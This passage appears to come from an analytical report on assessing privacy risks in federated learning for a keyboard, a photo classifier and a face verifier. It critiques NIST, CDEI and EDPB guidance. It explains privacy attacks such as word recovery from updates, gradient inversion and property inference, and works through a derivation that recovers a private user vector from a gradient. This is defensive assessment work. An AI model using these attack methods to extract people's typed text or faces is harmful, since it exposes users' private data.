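The assessor should start with word recovery because it takes little compute and exposes the text directly. The score should weight names and other rare words more heavily, since recovering one password matters more than recovering "the" a hundred times. The assessor should repeat the test on sums of updates, because aggregation did not stop word recovery from Gboard's output layer.

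The next test checks whether the finished model has memorised secrets. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's attack taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), recommends such tests, usually with canaries, alongside the theoretical privacy calculation. For federated learning with user-level privacy, it mentions a method that uses whole made-up participants as canaries. The method measures how closely the training result matches the direction of their updates, and it needs only one training run.

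The most important protection is user-level differential privacy, with the noise added before the operator can read either the updates or their sum. Google's 2026 system does this inside protected hardware, so the assessor also has to decide whether to trust that hardware. The keyboard should lose little accuracy, since Gboard's accuracy hardly changed when Google added a formal privacy guarantee. Removing the output biases is an easy extra precaution, but it is not enough without the noise.

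### Testing the photo classifier

Property inference is a better first test here than photo reconstruction, because modern networks resist reconstruction well when the photos are large. The assessor should use realistic albums in which most photos don't show the target, because the best published results came from batches that contained only people with the trait. The assessor should then use older photos to try to link updates to their owners.

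Gradient inversion should be the first threat considered if the classifier uses small, low-resolution pictures or if the company could change the model to make it leak more. Suliman and colleagues cite malicious attacks of this kind that recovered up to 80% of the data from sums of 100 phones' updates, so aggregation alone would not be enough protection.

If the server follows the procedure, secure aggregation over many phones blocks most property inference and linking, because both work best on a single phone's update. User-level noise protects the owner from anyone who has the finished model. To protect other people in the photos, the phone could run a face detector and leave out photos that show anyone. A furniture classifier would lose little, but one that has to recognise ties or glasses would lose many examples. The remaining photos would still reflect the owner's habits.

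### Testing the face verifier

With a face verifier, the assessor should try to rebuild a face from whatever the server receives. In FedFace the server receives the class vector, and in FedUV it receives the update, from which it may be able to calculate an embedding. The assessor should check whether the rebuilt face passes recognisers that the attack did not use, and whether people recognise it. If the server already has the class vectors, the assessor has no reason to start with the 2017 attack.

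Before choosing a protection, the company should explain why it needs customers' phones for training at all. It could train the network on photos from consenting volunteers and store each customer's template only on their own phone, as Apple does with Face ID. If a network trained this way isn't good enough, the company should use a method that keeps the class vectors or codewords on the phone, and protect the updates with secure aggregation and user-level noise. It should release only the layers that compute embeddings, and the assessor should test whether those layers reveal information about the participants.

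### A keyboard that needs both analyses

Some systems combine features of a keyboard and a face verifier. Suppose a keyboard adapts to its owner by adding a private vector $u$ to the embedding $h$ of the words typed so far. The score of word $k$ is then

$$z_k=w_k\cdot(h+u)+b_k .$$

The keyboard still outputs words, so it needs the same tests as any other keyboard. But $u$ represents one person, and all the text that shapes it comes from that person. Someone who obtained $u$ could put it into the shared model and see what the keyboard would suggest to that person.

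Keeping $u$ on the phone does not fully hide it. The gradient for the class vector of a typed word $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-1)(h+u),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gave the word. If the user typed an unusual word once, $p_c$ is close to 0 and the gradient is close to $-(h+u)$. For example, let $h=(2,1)$ and $u=(0.5,-1)$, so the gradient is about $(-2.5,0)$. An attacker who has already recovered the preceding words can run them through the shared network and calculate $h$. Reversing the sign of the gradient and subtracting $h$ gives

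$$(2.5,0)-(2,1)=(0.5,-1),$$

which is the private vector. This calculation follows from the formula and has not come from an experiment on a real keyboard. Several training steps, or several uses of the same word, would make the result less exact.

Recovered text helps the attacker find the vector, so the assessor should test text recovery first and vector recovery second. The assessor should then check whether vectors recovered in different rounds are similar enough to link them to the same phone. The phone should keep $u$ on the device and can delete it after each round, as in Federated Reconstruction. User-level noise on the shared parameters would limit both leaks, provided the operator can't see the update before the noise is added.

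### Clearing or condemning too much

A model that recognises nobody can still expose people. The updates to Gboard's old model revealed what people typed, and those to a gender classifier can reveal who appears in someone's photos. Asking question 3 uncovers the keyboard's problem, and if the server can read single updates, asking question 1 uncovers the gender classifier's.

Generic outputs do not guarantee that the finished model is safe either. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Haim and colleagues reconstructed training data from the parameters of a two-class classifier. A later study extended this to more classes, using simple, fully connected networks. These results are weak evidence about a large modern photo classifier, but they are a good reason to test one.

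The opposite mistake is to reject all federated learning because an attacker can redraw a face. Hitaj and colleagues' 2017 attack draws typical members of a class rather than particular training examples. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government blog post from a series produced with NIST, could encourage this mistake because it shows handwritten digits redrawn by that attack as an example of extracting "raw training data from model updates".

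Lyu and colleagues explain this limit more clearly and, like Melis and colleagues, stress that the attack depends on one participant holding a whole class whose members look alike. A face verifier with one person per phone meets that condition, but a chair classifier normally doesn't. Questions 2 and 4 reveal this difference. The 2017 attack was also one of the nine that Zhu and colleagues found ineffective in realistic training.

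Suliman and colleagues raise a more serious objection. If users have to trust the server anyway, they argue, federated learning may protect them no better than sending their data to a server that holds it only in memory and deletes it immediately after training. This is persuasive for a keyboard whose server can read each update, because the words are so easy to recover. It is less persuasive for a photo classifier, because a curious employee could copy a photo from the server's memory but would struggle to reconstruct it from an update.

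### What published threat guidance leaves out

Published guidance is most useful for question 1. CDEI separates input privacy, which protects the updates during training, from output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals. In a later post in the same series, NIST adds that a complete system needs both. That is good advice for all three systems, but it does not show which one has the most revealing updates.

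Lyu and colleagues sort attacks by what they target, whether the attacker is a participant or the server, how many rounds the attack takes, and what the attacker must already know. They also distinguish training among a few businesses from training on many consumer devices. Their table marks every attack that infers private data, including the 2017 one, as unsuitable for use against consumer devices. This is reasonable if the attacker is another phone owner, but not if it is the server's operator, because the later attack on Gboard needed only one phone's update and the model the server had sent to that phone.

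The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is broader. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The closest it comes to classifying systems by what the model learns is to divide them into predictive and generative. A photo classifier and a face verifier are both predictive, so the taxonomy does not separate them. Its discussion of privacy also covers only leaks from models already in use. An assessor who relied on it alone would miss attacks on updates, which are the main threat to a keyboard whose server receives the updates separately.

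On question 5, the taxonomy describes differential privacy as a limit on what an attacker can learn about each record, but reports that several studies found it ineffective against property inference. This matters for a photo classifier, where the sensitive fact may concern many photos at once.

The AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommend that projects begin by checking for personal data on the device, in the information that devices exchange, and in the resulting model. They suggest safeguards such as encrypting data on the device, secure aggregation, protected hardware and differential privacy, and warn that no single privacy technology solves everything. But they don't match the safeguards to what the model learns. A company following the list could add secure aggregation to FedFace, but the server would still need each person's class vector.

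The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion comes closest to addressing the task a model learns. It distinguishes models designed to provide information about the people in their training data from models designed to draw conclusions about other people. A face verifier can combine the two, with class vectors for the participants and shared layers that work on anyone. The opinion gives little help with such a system because it sets aside the first kind of model and concentrates on models not designed to reveal training data.

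For these other models, a presentation by the EDPB (2025) lists attacks that a model should resist before a company calls it anonymous: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction. The task a model has learned suggests which attack to consider first. Regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training text, is the most relevant for a finished keyboard model, and model inversion is the most relevant for a face verifier that still has its class vectors.

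In the EU, the natural place to record the answers to the six questions would be a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The 2024 opinion does not analyse these assessments.
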